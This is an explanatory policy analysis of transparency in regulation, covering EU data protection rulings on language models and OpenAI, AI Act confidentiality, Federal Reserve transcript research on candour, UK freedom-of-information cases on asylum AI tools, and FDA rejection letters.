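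When a model is trained on an article reporting that Elena Rossi won a tournament, the training process splits the article into fragments of words, called tokens, and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The trained model contains the weights but no readable copy of the article. Yet if someone asks who won the tournament, it may answer "Elena Rossi". Whether the GDPR covers the model depends on whether the weights themselves count as information about Rossi.

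Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. In the commissioner's view, a token such as "El" or "Ross" identifies nobody, and the weights record general relationships between tokens without singling out a person. IP addresses differ because they can lead back to an individual, which is why EU judges have treated them as personal data. The commissioner also argued that a correct answer about a person does not prove that the model stored the fact, because a model can produce true text by chance. Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the commissioner doubted that the law requires regulators to consider such attacks as a means of identification, since they may take disproportionate effort.

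It followed that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that Rossi can demand correction or deletion of what a chatbot produces about her, but not changes to the model. It also followed that a hospital does not break the law merely by using a model whose developer broke the law in training it. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of models in its 2023 guidance for public bodies.

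OpenAI had made much the same argument privately. At a hearing in Rome in April 2024, its representatives told the Garante that the model was not based on a database and consisted of strings of numbers and code that predict the most likely next word. They said that when somebody asked the company to delete information, it blocked the information in ChatGPT's answers and filtered it out of future training.

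Two months after the Hamburg paper, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Board for a formal opinion. The Irish regulator had recently secured Meta's agreement to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and needed a position that every authority would accept. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. The GDPR requires it to publish such opinions.

The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though the weights look nothing like the original text. A model counts as anonymous only if anyone is very unlikely to be able to extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, and users are very unlikely to be able to obtain such data through their questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider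 all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer must provide the evidence, such as records of how it filtered the data and how well the model resisted attacks.

The Hamburg data protection commissioner and the European Data Protection Board start from the same legal test, which asks what means of identification people are reasonably likely to use. The commissioner applied it once to all language models, based on how the technology works, while the Board wants each model assessed through testing. If testers can reliably extract a person's name from a model, the Board would treat the model as containing personal data, while the commissioner would regulate only the output.

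The hospital is also worse off under the Board's approach. If the model still contains personal data that the developer processed unlawfully, the hospital should check how the developer built the model before using it. If the model were truly anonymous, the developer's unlawful processing would not affect the hospital's use. The Board added that an authority may order a developer to delete the training data or, in a serious case, the model.

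This record is mixed on predictability. A company that relied on the Hamburg paper in August 2024 would have had to revise its position by the end of the year. The commissioner had at least labelled the paper a contribution to debate, and publishing each step of the argument made the disagreement easier to resolve. In 2025, the French authority used the Board's opinion in guidance on how developers can test whether the GDPR covers their model. The same year, a court in Cologne drew on the opinion when it refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public posts.

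The opinion may not settle the matter. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case involving the EU's bank resolution body, that the same coded data can be personal for one holder but not for another who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A hospital that cannot extract data from a model could try to argue from that ruling that the model contains no personal data as far as the hospital is concerned, even though the Board told authorities to consider whether other people could extract it.

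The opinion gives 27 countries a common method, but each authority must still apply it to each model, often using evidence that only the developer holds. It therefore saved less work than a single answer would have. The Board did not address some other issues, including sensitive data such as health records.

### The Italian fine and the court in Rome

On 20 December 2024, three days after the Board adopted its opinion, the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. It had taken the decision on 2 November, so its reasoning did not draw on the opinion. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the 2023 data breach, had not identified a legal basis for training before the launch, had not properly informed people, and had not checked users' ages. It also found that the company had run the media campaign without first agreeing its content with the Garante, and ordered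 a new six-month campaign.

The published text is unusually detailed, setting out OpenAI's defences at length beside the Garante's answers and quoting the Board's guidelines on contracts, fines and privacy by design. An authority elsewhere could reuse much of it. The Garante redacted OpenAI's early revenue in Italy and five consecutive points of the company's defence on the data breach. Without the revenue figure, readers could not easily judge whether the fine was proportionate, which OpenAI disputed. The company's assessment of its legal basis for training also stayed private, though the Garante disclosed that OpenAI completed a first draft on 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch.

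The decision was overturned over which authority had the power to take it. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had formally opened its case. The GDPR does not specify what happens to a pending case when a company acquires an EU base. In Opinion 8/2019, which France and Sweden requested, the Board had concluded that the case moves to the lead authority.

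The Garante read the opinion as covering only ongoing violations. It sent the false statements about people to Ireland because it classed them as continuing, and kept the rest, which it classed as finished before February 2024. Any reader can see a tension in its reasoning, because it treated the failures on transparency, legal basis and age checks as complete on the day ChatGPT launched but, when setting the fine, described them as lasting until 30 March 2023.

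The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision in March. The judge accepted that the Board's opinion is not binding but treated it as an authoritative guide. The Board had written that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing violations, which the judge took to mean that it can also arise with finished ones. The test is whether an authority has already taken its final decision when the company acquires its base. If the answer depended on the type of violation, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority could act. The judge also noted that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

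The Garante's reading had some support in a footnote to the taskforce report, which, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, mentioned transfer to the lead authority for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". A published opinion and a later published summary of the same rule thus left room for two readings. National authorities acted on both, and the rule became predictable only when a judge chose between them.

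The publication of Opinion 8/2019 helped OpenAI win. Without it, the company's lawyers would have had to argue from articles of the GDPR that do not address the problem. Publishing the fine added little to OpenAI's case, because a regulator must give its reasons to the company it fines whether or not it publishes them. The Garante's legal position was weak, and its own lawyers had had access for five years to the opinion that OpenAI used against it.

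It is less clear whether the ruling corrected an error, because the judge never considered whether the Garante was right that OpenAI had broken the law at launch. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling may leave nobody able to act, since Ireland probably cannot punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any connection with the country. They suggest that the Court of Justice should decide.

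Their criticism had to wait for the judge's reasons, which became available on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land. The Forum's commentator, writing the day after the ruling, could only ask whether the court had objected to the size of the fine or to the findings. Readers who saw only the outcome could have believed that ChatGPT had been cleared.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has since taken its decision off its website, describing the removal as temporary and citing the judgment. Copies survive on legal news sites, but regulators will no longer find the analysis in the obvious place. Leaving the text up with a prominent note about the annulment would have served readers better, because most of the reasoning concerns issues that the judge did not address.

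### Other AI products and the public register

Later cases suggest that published decisions make a single regulator's conduct fairly predictable. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for three failings it had also found at OpenAI: no proper legal basis, poor information for users and no age checks. A developer that had read the ChatGPT orders could have anticipated these findings.

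Predictability does not guarantee compliance. In January 2025 the Garante blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, after the companies behind it told the authority that EU law did not apply to them (Chiara, 2025). *Establish, Then Escape?* reports that by mid-2026 about a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel because it had no EU base. These parallel investigations are strong evidence against the claim that publication prevents duplicated work, since by then the authorities had the Italian decision, the taskforce report and a Europe-wide opinion to draw on. The law gives each authority its own territory, and reading another authority's analysis does not give it the power to act on that authority's behalf.

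The quickest results came from confidential negotiation or court action. After nearly a year of talks with the Irish authority, Meta resumed training in May 2025 with clearer notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards. In 2024 the same authority went to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. No published decision explained these outcomes, so other developers could see what Meta and X had done, but not which of the changes the law required.

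The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) keeps a public register of final decisions in one-stop-shop cases and publishes digests of cases on particular themes. A lead authority can look up how others handled a similar complaint before it drafts its own decision. National law affects how much of each decision appears, so some entries omit the company's name.

The register collects only decisions taken through the one-stop shop, so it omits national authorities' decisions against companies with no EU base. The fines on OpenAI and Luka and the DeepSeek block are therefore missing, and anyone looking for Europe's early decisions on chatbots would have to search national websites in several languages. The register also omits negotiated outcomes such as Meta's unless they end in a formal decision.

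### What the AI Act lets regulators publish

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds new regulators with more technical information to protect. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on AI and data protection law, explains that the GDPR already binds data protection authorities' staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a wider duty on the European Commission, national authorities and the private bodies that certify AI systems. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, national security, and the conduct of legal proceedings. They may request only the data they strictly need.

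Article 78 protects information that regulators obtain from others, but does not forbid them from publishing their own legal reasoning. An authority could explain why a recruitment tool counts as high-risk without revealing how the tool ranks applicants. This is harder when the conclusion depends on confidential facts. If a regulator finds a system unsafe because of a flaw visible only in its source code, it may have to leave the most convincing evidence out of its published analysis. The duty of confidentiality has no general end date, and Söderlund notes that trade secret protection can also last indefinitely.

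Article 57 of the EU AI Act covers regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. The company can show the report to other regulators and to certification bodies, which must take it into account in the company's favour. The Commission and the board of national AI regulators can read it if the company consents, but it can be published only if both the company and the authority agree.

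This arrangement allows some reuse without publication, much as some drug regulators rely on a foreign agency's reviews. But the company controls who reads the report, and a company whose system did badly has good reason to refuse access, so the published reports will probably be the favourable ones. Authorities can partly make up for this through the annual reports they must write on their sandboxes, which cover incidents and lessons learnt and must be put online in full or in summary. They can use these to warn other developers about a common failure without naming the company that suffered it.

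The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main decisions, including the names of the parties and any penalties. The AI Act as adopted requires countries to report their fines to the Commission each year but has no equivalent duty to publish enforcement decisions. The amendments that the EU institutions agreed in May 2026 chiefly changed how the Act applies to industrial systems and products that other laws already cover, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026).

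An authority can still publish voluntarily, as the Garante did under the GDPR. But without a common duty to publish, developers may learn the reasons for a fine in one country and only its amount in another. The GDPR cases suggest this would be a loss, since regulators reused one another's published reasoning even when they did not share cases.

### The EU's own legal advice

*Sweden and Turco v Council* (2008) is the leading ruling on public access to the EU institutions' legal advice. It matters for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models.

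Maurizio Turco, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Council, which represents national governments, to let him see its lawyers' opinion on a proposed law about conditions for asylum seekers. The Council refused, arguing that releasing such advice could cast doubt on the legality of the laws it adopted and make its lawyers less independent.

The Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It reasoned that openness gives laws more legitimacy, and that citizens are more likely to doubt a law's validity if they can't see the debate about it. If someone puts improper pressure on the lawyers, the institution should stop the pressure instead of hiding the advice. Under the Court's test, the institution must first check that the document is legal advice, whatever its title. It must then show a foreseeable, not merely hypothetical, risk that releasing the document would harm its ability to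 get frank and complete advice. Finally, it must consider whether a public interest in disclosure outweighs that harm.

Institutions must therefore, in principle, release legal advice about proposed laws. They may still refuse if the advice is especially sensitive or reaches well beyond the law under debate, but they have to give detailed reasons. This goes further than US law, under which people seeking an agency's legal advice usually have to show that the agency adopted it.

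Later rulings limited this openness in enforcement cases. In 2010 the Court held that the Commission may presume, without examining each document, that releasing its file on a state aid case would harm the investigation. A requester must rebut the presumption for a particular document or show an overriding public interest in its release. The Court extended this approach to mergers, cartels and cases against member states. In a 2012 merger case it also let the Commission withhold internal documents because litigation over the decision was still under way.

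Under these rulings, access to the AI Office's legal advice would depend on its subject. The Turco ruling would favour releasing Commission lawyers' advice on a proposed amendment to the AI Act. If they advised on whether a named developer had broken the Act, the Commission would probably claim the presumption against disclosure for its whole investigation file, and other regulators examining the same model would have to rely on confidential exchange. The Commission could therefore most easily withhold the advice that could help most with the next case.

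## Does publication make officials less candid?

The US Office of Legal Counsel and the Council of the EU have both defended secrecy by arguing that publication would deprive them of frank advice. Researchers struggle to test this claim because they rarely see what officials say in private, but the US Federal Reserve is an exception. For about 17 years, staff kept a full record of its rate-setting committee's meetings while most members believed that nobody was keeping one. Economists can therefore compare how the same people talked before and after they learned that the public would read their words.

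### The Federal Reserve transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates and normally meets eight times a year. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional reserve banks take part in its meetings. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes and typed nearly verbatim transcripts. They recorded over the tapes but kept the transcripts.

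Most members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned on a conference call in October 1993 that transcripts of their past meetings had been kept. At the time, Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be less secretive. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that members needed to try out half-formed ideas, and warned that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed to release the old transcripts after five years. Members expected the same rule to apply to future meetings, and the Fed formally adopted it in February 1995.

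Formal votes are a poor measure of candour, because committee members settle most of their differences before they vote. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found an official dissent rate of 7.5%, against a rate of about 30% for disagreement voiced in discussions of the short-term interest rate. Meade also cites a finding of a similar gap at the US Supreme Court, where justices in the late 1800s dissented in 40% of their private conference votes but only 9% of their published ones.

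Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used transcripts of 72 Federal Reserve policy committee meetings between 1989 and 1997 to measure how often members spoke against Greenspan's proposals. Members did so less often after the committee decided in 1993 to publish its transcripts. A 2004 version of the paper found the drop in discussions of both current interest rates and the committee's stated leaning on future ones. Meade and Stasavage presented this as one drawback of openness, to be weighed against gains in accountability, which they did not measure.

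*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) covers a longer period, with 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chairman by a quarter of a percentage point or more in 29% of their recommendations. Afterwards, adjusting for economic conditions, the rate fell by about ten percentage points for governors and four for regional presidents.

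A weakness of before-and-after comparisons is that other things changed too. The economy grew steadily through the later 1990s, leaving officials less to argue about, and President Clinton appointed more academic economists as governors.

### Better preparation and less debate

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to separate the effect of publication from other changes over the same period. They studied what the 19 members serving in October 1993 said over the four years on either side. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program that sorts text into topics to measure what each member talked about. They also compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more, while a recession or a new fashion in economics affects everyone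 in the room.

The committee discussed policy in two stages. Members first presented their views of the economy, which they had weeks to prepare. Greenspan then proposed an interest rate and the others responded, mostly without preparation. The table shows the changes after November 1993 as a percentage of the earlier average. The columns for newer members show how much more they changed than a colleague with 20 more years in the Fed.

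| What members did | Economic discussion: average member | Economic discussion: newer members' extra change | Policy discussion: average member | Policy discussion: newer members' extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | up 10% (weak evidence) | no clear difference | up 30% | no clear difference |
| Separate statements | no clear change | no clear difference | down 16% | down 34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | no clear difference | down 29% | down 52% |
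| Numbers cited | up 53% | up 48% | up 45% | up 78% |

Members arrived with more data and, in the policy discussion, read out fewer but longer statements. Compared with veterans, newer members raised a wider range of subjects in the economic discussion than before, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, again compared with veterans, they kept to a narrower range, and their estimated likelihood of going along with Greenspan rose by 3.5%.

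The evidence that dissent fell is weaker than the evidence that style changed. On Hansen and colleagues' measure, the average member became no less likely to dissent. They also compared newer members with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent, and found no significant difference. Some of the fall in the number of statements may come from light editing of the transcripts, which the Fed began after 1993 and which may have removed short interjections. But editing would not easily explain why newer members changed more than veterans. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of the differences between newer members and veterans.

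To weigh the better preparation against the thinner debate, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence, meaning how far other members later took up the subjects that member had raised. Newer members' influence on the committee rose by 1% to 7% relative to veterans', depending on the measure, and their influence on Greenspan rose by up to 12%. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, but they did not claim that US monetary policy improved. Influence is only a rough guide to the value of what someone said, because colleagues may take up a subject because it is safe or fashionable.

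Iaryczower and colleagues examined the quality of recommendations more directly. They used a statistical model of voting to estimate how often each member recommended the right policy for the state of the economy. Publication made the right recommendation more likely overall, although secrecy did better in booms. In their account, members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their habitual leanings towards higher or lower rates. If so, some of the lost disagreement had little value. Their model reduces every recommendation to "tighter" or "looser" and every economy to boom or recession, so the estimate should carry less weight than the counts of questions and statements.

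### Why the delay and the names matter

Fed transcripts come out after five years, too late to move markets or upset the decisions they record. But they attribute every remark to a named speaker, so they can still affect careers. Regional presidents serve five-year terms that their banks can renew, and many members later look for other jobs. The Fed's experience therefore suggests that a delay protects decisions much better than it protects officials' candor.

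An AI regulator has even less to gain from delaying publication, since a report on a particular model has little practical use after five years. Removing names looks more promising. If an agency published an analysis under its own name, outsiders could not easily judge the junior official who wrote it, and that official would have less reason to write cautiously. Colleagues and superiors would still know who wrote it, but they know that under secrecy too. In a 1987 book, written when the Fed was not publishing transcripts, a former president of the St. Louis Fed remarked that young presidents with careers to think of were milder in opposing the governors.

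The Bank of England's rate-setters argue freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publish transcripts of the second day after an eight-year delay and keep the first day private. A regulator could similarly publish its finished staff analysis and keep the managers' debate about it private.

Fed committee members also find it harder to talk outside their meetings than officials in most government bodies, who can phone each other. The committee follows a policy close to the US law on open meetings, which discourages it from making decisions informally, although Greenspan did see governors one by one before meetings. Hansen and colleagues dropped the governors from their sample to check whether those private conversations explained their findings, and the results became stronger.

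### What British officials and researchers reported

Researchers in Britain relied mostly on interviews and surveys because they had no secret transcripts to compare. Robert Hazell and colleagues at University College London's Constitution Unit studied the UK Freedom of Information Act between 2007 and 2011. They did 175 interviews, mainly with officials, surveyed people who had made requests, and analysed press stories, case law and authorities' logs of what they had released. They looked for three kinds of chilling effect: less frank advice, poorer records, and less information reaching the government from outside.

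University College London's *Evaluating Freedom of Information* reports that the research team found no evidence that freedom of information made officials less candid. When officials failed to record or share something properly, they usually had other reasons, such as fear of leaks. The university wrote this account to show the research's influence, so it has an interest in a clear result. Parliament's Justice Committee summarised the same findings a little more cautiously, calling the effect "negligible to marginal".

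The committee reviewed the Act in 2012, hearing 37 witnesses and receiving 140 written submissions, according to PSA Parliaments (2018). Some of the most senior witnesses disagreed with the researchers. Lord O'Donnell, who had recently retired as head of the civil service, said that officials would find ways of giving advice that the Act did not cover, and that phone bills for calls between ministers had gone up, as Civil Service World reported. By contrast, Panopticon's *Justice committee's report on FOIA* (2012) records that the Information Commissioner disputed that the Act had a chilling effect in practice and opposed an absolute exemption for high-level policy discussions.

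The Justice Committee could not conclude with any certainty that the Freedom of Information Act 2000 had caused a chilling effect. It accepted that the most senior policy-makers might face a difficulty, even if only one "of perception", according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims*. In the committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2012), its chairman said that the existing protections were enough if officials used them properly.

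Three years later the government tried again, appointing a five-member commission to consider whether the Act gave officials enough "safe space". One member, the former minister Jack Straw, had already called the Act a mistake. The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016) received more than 30,000 written responses, nearly all through campaigns to defend the Act. None came from a central government department, where the chilling effect was said to occur. O'Donnell appeared again at the commission's two days of hearings.

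The commission's most useful evidence was on how often internal policy papers are released. Central government received over 400,000 requests between 2005 and 2015 and relied on section 35, the exemption for policy-making, about 8,000 times. Only 213 of those refusals went to the Information Commissioner, who fully supported the department in 58% of them overall and in 83% in 2015. Even the newspapers' trade body called the Commissioner's approach sensible. The commission concluded that the Act as a whole was generally working well, which came "to some surprise", according to Worthy and Hazell in *Disruptive or beneficial?*. It decided that the policy-making exemption should stay subject to the public interest test, and it criticised departments for withholding bland or factual material merely to avoid setting a precedent.

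These figures measure how well the law protects advice, not whether advice became less frank. They help explain why the researchers found so little, since officials writing policy papers in those years had good reason to expect them to stay private. The Fed's members, by contrast, knew that everything they said would be published. A regulator that routinely published its analyses would be closer to the Fed's position, so the British findings offer only limited reassurance.

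Senior officials and researchers disagree for other reasons too. O'Donnell was talking about ministers and their closest advisers, while the Constitution Unit interviewed 56 officials across eight central departments. A study that broad could easily miss an effect confined to a small group at the top. Senior officials also had something to gain, because the government of the day wanted to amend the Act. Neither side could produce the evidence that would settle the question, which is the advice officials decided not to write down.

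The two accounts partly agree. O'Donnell complained mainly that frank advice had moved to the telephone, where it left no record. The researchers agreed that record-keeping was sometimes poor but blamed leaks and changes in working habits. Messaging apps have since made it easier to move advice out of official records. *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* (Worthy, 2025), by one of the Constitution Unit's former researchers, discusses the risk that private channels will undermine the Act. A lack of records would be a serious loss for a body that tests AI systems even if its advice stayed frank, because the next team could not look up why its predecessors had worried about a particular model.

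### The asylum tools decision

The UK Home Office refused a request for information about its evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools used to process asylum claims. It cited section 35(1)(a) on the formulation of government policy, section 41(1) on information received in confidence, and section 40(2) on personal information. On 8 June 2026 the Information Commissioner decided that the department was entitled to rely on sections 35(1)(a) and 41(1), according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

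*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) describes the department's two tools of this kind, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One summarises applicants' interview transcripts. The other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in an applicant's country by searching policy documents. Because both write new text, they can leave out something that matters. If an applicant described two arrests and the summary mentioned one, a caseworker who relied on it might judge the claim weaker than it was.

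The Home Office published a summary of its findings, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, covering small pilots between May and December 2024. A minister's answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, gives the main figures. Specialists checked every AI-generated summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the caseworkers who used the rest, 23% were not fully confident in them.

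*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the digital rights charity Open Rights Group, objects that the published findings do not show how the errors were distributed, for example by nationality or language. An average error rate of 9% could hide a much higher rate for speakers of one language. An applicant from that group, or their lawyer, would need the breakdown to argue that the tool was unfair.

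Section 35(1)(a) requires no proof of harm, so the main dispute is over the public interest. The usual argument for refusal is that officials need a safe space to consider awkward interim results, without defending each one in public, while they are still deciding whether to adopt a tool and with what checks. The argument for disclosure is that the public has an interest in knowing how reliable a tool is when it is used to help decide whether someone may be sent back to danger. The Act also requires authorities to give particular regard to the public interest in disclosing factual information that informed a decision.

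The safe space argument depends on timing. Caseworkers across the department have used the search tool since July 2025 and the summarising tool since April 2026, so both were in full use by the time the Commissioner ruled. The Commissioner judges the balance as it stood when the department dealt with the request, which may have been earlier. The argument was reasonable for the summarising tool while the department was still deciding whether to adopt it. For the search tool, it would have been weak at any time after July 2025, unless officials were planning to change the tool or its use. A department could also claim that policy is always developing, and the safe space would then always cover a tool that it updates every few months.

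The 2016 commission wanted to replace section 35(1)(a) with an exemption for any internal communication about government policy, including its implementation and evaluation. It argued that disputes over whether officials were still "formulating" a policy wasted time. The old wording still applied in 2026. Under the commission's version, the Home Office's evaluation would clearly have fallen under the exemption, and the only question would have been whether the public interest favoured disclosure.

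Section 41 covers only information that an authority obtained from someone else, on terms that would let that person sue over its release. A supplier's description of how it built or configured a tool could qualify. The error rates that the Home Office's own specialists recorded should not, unless releasing them would reveal what the supplier had said in confidence. The two exemptions therefore protect different parts of an evaluation, and a department that relied only on section 41 would normally have to release the rest.

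The research on candour gives only modest support to the Home Office's refusal to publish. An evaluation that reports error rates and a staff survey resembles the prepared half of a Fed meeting, where publication led members to bring more data, and has little in common with the improvised half, where debate suffered. On that evidence, the Home Office could have published the full results and kept back the discussion of what to do about them. Officials who expect publication might still design an easier test or leave out a question whose answer they fear, even if every number they report is correct. Neither the Fed studies nor the British studies tested that risk.

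The case does not settle how the law treats such evaluations, since the Commissioner's decisions set no formal precedent. In December 2025 the Commissioner had also let the Home Office withhold its data protection impact assessments for a facial-matching project, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025). But a tribunal ruled against the tax authority, HMRC, after someone asked about its use of generative AI in handling claims for research tax relief. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* reports that the judges found the harm HMRC predicted speculative and outweighed by the case for openness. They ordered HMRC to confirm whether it held the information and then release it or cite another exemption. Their reasons included evidence that HMRC's secrecy was discouraging companies from making legitimate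 claims.

The Home Office uses its asylum tools and does not regulate them, so the case is limited evidence about regulators. Its staff were assessing a project that their own department wanted to succeed, so a frank report could embarrass their superiors. A regulator's staff have less reason to soften their findings about faults in a company's product, and publishing those findings may make the regulator look better. But a regulator usually gets more of its evidence from the company, so the confidentiality exemption would probably cover more of the file.

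## US drug reviews and rejection letters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. For decades it has published its staff's analyses of named products, but until 2025 almost only for drugs it had approved. When the FDA turned a drug down, it gave its reasons to the company, which decided how much to tell anyone else.

### What the FDA releases with an approval

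To get a drug approved, a company sends the FDA its trial results and a description of how it makes the drug. Physicians at the agency judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, statisticians check the company's calculations, and chemists examine the manufacturing. After approval, the agency posts their reviews on its website as an approval package, together with its letters to the company and legal papers on matters such as patents.

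A 2007 law gives the FDA 30 days to post the package for a drug with a new active ingredient. The package must include a summary of any disagreements within the review team and how managers resolved them. Neither the reviewer nor a manager may change a scientific review once it is final.

Before posting the reviews, staff black out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which FOIA's Exemption 4 protects. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use by dropping the requirement to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A company's data can now count as confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The exemption covers only information that the government obtained from outside, so it clearly protects a company's tablet recipe but much less clearly protects a reviewer's opinion that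 the tablet does not work.

Reviewers have disagreed sharply in documents they knew the agency would publish. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, based on a trial in 12 boys. The review team thought the evidence did not show that the drug worked, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled the team. Ellis Unger, a senior official, appealed against her decision, but the commissioner let it stand. The agency then posted the memos from both sides.

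One bitter dispute is weak evidence about routine reviews, and the form of the document may matter too. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025) notes that the agency has since adopted a template that combines the separate reviews into one. Critics fear that the template loses detail and dissenting views. Ulrich and Lurie work for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that campaigns for more disclosure.

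Outsiders have used the packages to correct the public record. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and several colleagues compared the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals. FDA reviewers had judged about half of the 74 trials positive, but 94% of the trials published in journals looked positive. Most trials with negative or doubtful results had either gone unpublished or been published with a more favourable slant, so a doctor who relied on the journals would have overrated the drugs.

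Researchers have also used the packages to judge the FDA. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* used the files on drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017. According to *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, it found that the more recent of the 273 approvals rested on fewer main trials with less rigorous designs.

### Why rejection letters stayed secret

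When the FDA cannot approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter", in which staff describe the deficiencies and often recommend fixes. Many companies do the extra work and get approval later. The consultancy Avalere Health found that 37% of drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) received such a letter in the 2018–2022 funding cycle, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

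Before 2025, the public could learn the contents of an FDA rejection letter in only a few ways (DLA Piper, 2025). The company could describe the letter in a press release or investor filing, someone could obtain a redacted copy under FOIA, or the FDA could include the letter in the approval package if it later approved the drug. Letters about drugs that never reached the market were therefore the hardest to see.

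The FDA's legal reason for withholding rejection letters was a regulation that forbids it to reveal that an unapproved application exists, unless the company has already done so. Publishing a rejection would reveal the application. This reason was weak for most drugs, because companies had announced 97.6% of the new drug and biologic applications filed in 2016, according to the agency's own research, cited by Ulrich and Lurie. The rule also kept the agency quiet when companies misstated its views. Ulrich and Lurie know of no case in which it corrected such a statement during a review.

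In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing each rejection letter when the agency sent it. The eye-care company Bausch + Lomb warned that this could reveal confidential trial designs, while the drug maker GSK gave qualified support, according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. The agency did not act on the proposal.

Scott Gottlieb, who became commissioner in 2017, tried again to publish the letters and gave up. After leaving office, he wrote that the problem "was never industry objections" but the number of people needed to redact the letters, as quoted in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The agency already struggles to keep up with FOIA requests. It received nearly 12,000 in fiscal year 2024 and ended the year with 3,967 requests and appeals unresolved, and in 2025 the government cut many of the staff who handle them.

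### What companies said about their rejections

In 2015 Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, and five FDA colleagues published a study in the medical journal *BMJ* that tested whether companies' announcements were an adequate substitute for the rejection letters. The researchers could read the letters because they worked at the agency. They split each of 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013 into statements of individual problems, then looked for matching statements in the company's press release. Any statement on the same issue counted as a match.

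*FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that companies' press releases mentioned 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons for rejecting their drugs, or 14%. For safety and efficacy, they mentioned 52 of 341 reasons, or 15%. Companies issued no press release after 11 of the letters, and in another 13 cases the release matched none of the FDA's reasons. The agency asked for a new trial of safety or efficacy in 32 letters, and companies left 13 of those requests out of their press releases. In seven letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

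Industry lawyers Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, objected that the study had not separated important reasons for rejection from minor ones. They also suspected that the agency was less concerned with public health than frustrated at having to stay silent while companies criticised it. The first objection weakens the 14% figure, because the letters contained about 11 reasons each and no company would put them all in a press release. But it does little to explain why companies left out deaths or the need for a new trial, either of which could decide whether a drug reaches patients.

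A later study by FDA staff found that companies also disclose little about rejections at an earlier stage, when the agency sends a "refuse-to-file" letter because an application is too incomplete to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these letters. Companies disclosed receiving 16 of them, and disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave across all 103.

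### The FDA starts publishing, and stops

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, citing the 2015 study as evidence that companies often misrepresent the agency's reasons for rejecting drugs. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said that drug developers and investors wanted predictability. All the letters concerned drugs that the agency had since approved, and most of the letters were already available in approval packages. The main gain was that readers could search them in one place.

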